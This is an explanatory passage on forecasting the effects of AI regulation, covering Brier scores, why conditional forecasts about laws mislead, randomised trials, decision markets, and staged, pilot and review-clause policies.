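The chance of a late launch rises to 62% and the chance of no launch to 23%. The expected number of reports is then about 18, below the break-even figure. If the invitation comes, the expected number rises to about 37. The government would know this four months before the law applies. The sign hardly helps to distinguish a late launch from no launch, so the forecaster would need a different sign for that, such as whether the developer is still hiring local staff.

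Many signs that sound important are uninformative. Williams and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and to say how particular events before 2030 would change their forecasts. A North Korean nuclear test would not change the median forecast. A deliberate nuclear detonation outside a test would quadruple the median expert's figure, but the experts gave it only a 1% chance. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and thought it would more than double the risk, so it is a more useful event to watch. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, has also tested having experts draw up "conditional trees" of such events to find informative questions.

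### Scoring the forecast

The *Brier score* measures how far a forecast's probabilities were from what happened. It adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes, so with three outcomes it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. If the developer in the example launches late, the forecaster's score is

(0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.86

Someone who was certain that the developer would launch on time would score 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

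| What the developer does | Score of the 60/30/10 forecast | Score of a forecast certain of a launch on time |
|---|---|---|
| Launches on time | 0.26 | 0 |
| Launches late | 0.86 | 2 |
| Doesn't launch | 1.26 | 2 |

The overconfident forecaster gets the better score in the most likely case, so a single result is weak evidence about who forecasts well. If ten similar developers split six, three and one, the overconfident forecaster will average 0.80 and the other 0.54, where lower is better. The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

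The score covers only the responses. If the developer launches late, an evaluator can also compare the number of reports with the predicted 20. But she can't check the figures of 40 and 0 for the other two responses, or the assumption that there would have been no reports without the law. A similar country without the law might provide some evidence about that assumption. She should also keep the original forecast and date every revision, because a forecast revised in December is weak evidence of what anyone could have predicted in March.

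### Why conditional questions can mislead

People often ask forecasters how likely an AI disaster is if a law passes and how likely it is if the law fails. The difference between the two answers can be a very poor estimate of the law's effect. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a blog post from a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example. The company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 about a law pausing the training of the largest AI models in the United States before the end of 2026. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event with over $1 billion in damages if the pause became law, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of becoming law, and expected Congress to pass one so quickly only after a severe shock. It attributed the higher chance of large damages to that shock, not to the pause.

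Human forecasters also treat AI policy as dependent on events. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, held a workshop on AI policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that participants gave a 30% chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% otherwise.

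A difference like that can completely hide the effect of a good policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a moderate catastrophe. After one, the chance of a much worse disaster is 40% without compute limits and 20% with them. If there is no moderate catastrophe, the chances are 4% and 2%. The limits therefore halve the danger in both cases. But if governments adopt them with the workshop's probabilities, the conditional forecasts are:

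- disaster if governments adopt the limits: (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 9.7%;
- disaster if they don't: (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 9.9%.

A legislator comparing these figures would think that the limits did almost nothing.

In Aldred's report, participants put the chance that AI agents would repeatedly improve themselves at 90% without certain restrictions on access to AI models, and at 67% with them. Aldred concludes that the restrictions could have a high impact. They might, but a government that adopted them would probably take other precautions too, and the question doesn't separate the effects of the restrictions from those of the other precautions. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

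### Better questions about effects

One remedy is to ask forecasters to count only what a policy would cause, not what its adoption would reveal about the world, as Williams and colleagues did. An arms treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, might reduce the number of weapons, but it would also be a sign that relations had improved. Participants were to count only the reduction in weapons. They also had to assume that work on each policy would begin immediately, so they did not have to guess what would lead governments to adopt it. The median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network between nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster said 15%. Estimates of this kind are the right ones for judging a policy, but nobody can be sure that participants followed the instruction.

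Another remedy is to specify the level of danger in the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies and sellers of synthetic DNA had certain safeguards. Both figures assume equally capable AI, so the difference can't arise because governments required safeguards in response to more dangerous AI. The difference could still partly reflect other reasons for adopting safeguards, such as a recent attack.

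Random assignment removes the problem more reliably. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial with novices in a biology laboratory. The organisers randomly chose which novices could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the forecasts for the two groups was a forecast of the models' effect.

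The median forecast was that 27% of novices with the models would complete the main tasks, compared with 12% of those without. In fact, 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of those without completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sixty-five of the forecasters then answered a second survey on a related question, the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their earlier estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

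Legislatures won't usually adopt laws at random, but they could do so occasionally. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight (2022) suggests rolling a 20-sided die before making a decision that people have bet on. If the die lands on any number from 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the decision maker flips a coin to choose, and the bets count. Bettors then have a reason to predict what each option would cause.

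Dynomight also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to count only bets on nearly tied votes, where the result is almost arbitrary. This avoids deciding by coin flip, but companies may expect a law that passed by one vote to be repealed soon. Their response would then be a poor guide to how they would react to a law with broad support.

Paying forecasters for accuracy can also give them a reason to misreport if the decision maker uses their forecasts. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two programmers. The current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's true chance is 70% and that B's forecast is right. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because B's forecast needed no correction and nobody will find out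 how A would have done. She can profit by raising A's forecast to 70% and pushing B's below that, so that the manager hires A.

Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters have a reliable reason to be honest only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen. Their simplest scheme divides the payment by that chance, so a forecast about an option with a 5% chance counts 20 times as much if that option is chosen. Making the choice less random therefore increases the organiser's possible loss.

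FutureSearch avoids randomisation by limiting its causal forecasts to decisions that one well-informed person will make soon and can't easily reverse, such as awarding a grant. It also instructs the AI forecaster not to hold other people's behaviour fixed. The company says this works about as well as a good human adviser, but it reports no test of that claim in the post. Laws rarely meet FutureSearch's conditions, because many people vote on them and a later legislature can repeal them. FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not fixed its example about the pause.

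### Policies that produce evidence

A government can also introduce a policy in a way that reveals how people respond. With *staged dates*, it might apply a reporting duty to a randomly chosen half of developers this year and to the other half next year. The difference between the groups in the first year would estimate the duty's effect. The drawback is that the second group wouldn't have to report for a year. Developers in that group also know the duty is coming, so they may prepare early or hurry to launch before it applies to them, and either would distort the comparison. With only ten developers, one unusual company would change its group's average a lot.

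A *pilot* limits the damage from a bad rule because it applies for a short time or to a few companies. But companies may not make expensive changes for a temporary rule, and they may behave unusually well or badly if the result will decide whether the rule becomes permanent. A small pilot is also weak evidence of how foreign governments would respond to the full policy.

Reporting duties can supply the missing baseline if they start before the regulator proposes a rule. The regulator can then compare developers' earlier training and launch plans with what they later did. Reporting takes up companies' time and may expose trade secrets. Companies that know how the regulator will use the plans also have a reason to exaggerate them, so that later cuts appear to result from the rule.

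A *review clause* sets a date for the government to check the forecast and change the rule. Its main drawback is that developers will respond to the expected change as well as to the rule. Suppose the developer in the example must spend $12 million to comply, and the government will review the law after a year. Delaying the launch until the review would cost the developer $4 million in lost profit. If the review has a probability q of abolishing the duty, waiting saves an average of q × $12 million, so the developer will wait if q is above one third. At the review, officials may see the late launch and conclude that the law is too burdensome, even though the prospect of a review caused the delay.

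The government can reduce this uncertainty by stating in advance which findings would lead it to change the law, which makes the review more like an announced rule than a one-off decision. But if it promises to relax the duty whenever launches are late, developers will have another reason to delay them. It would do better to use evidence that developers can't easily influence, such as the number of unreported incidents that independent researchers find.
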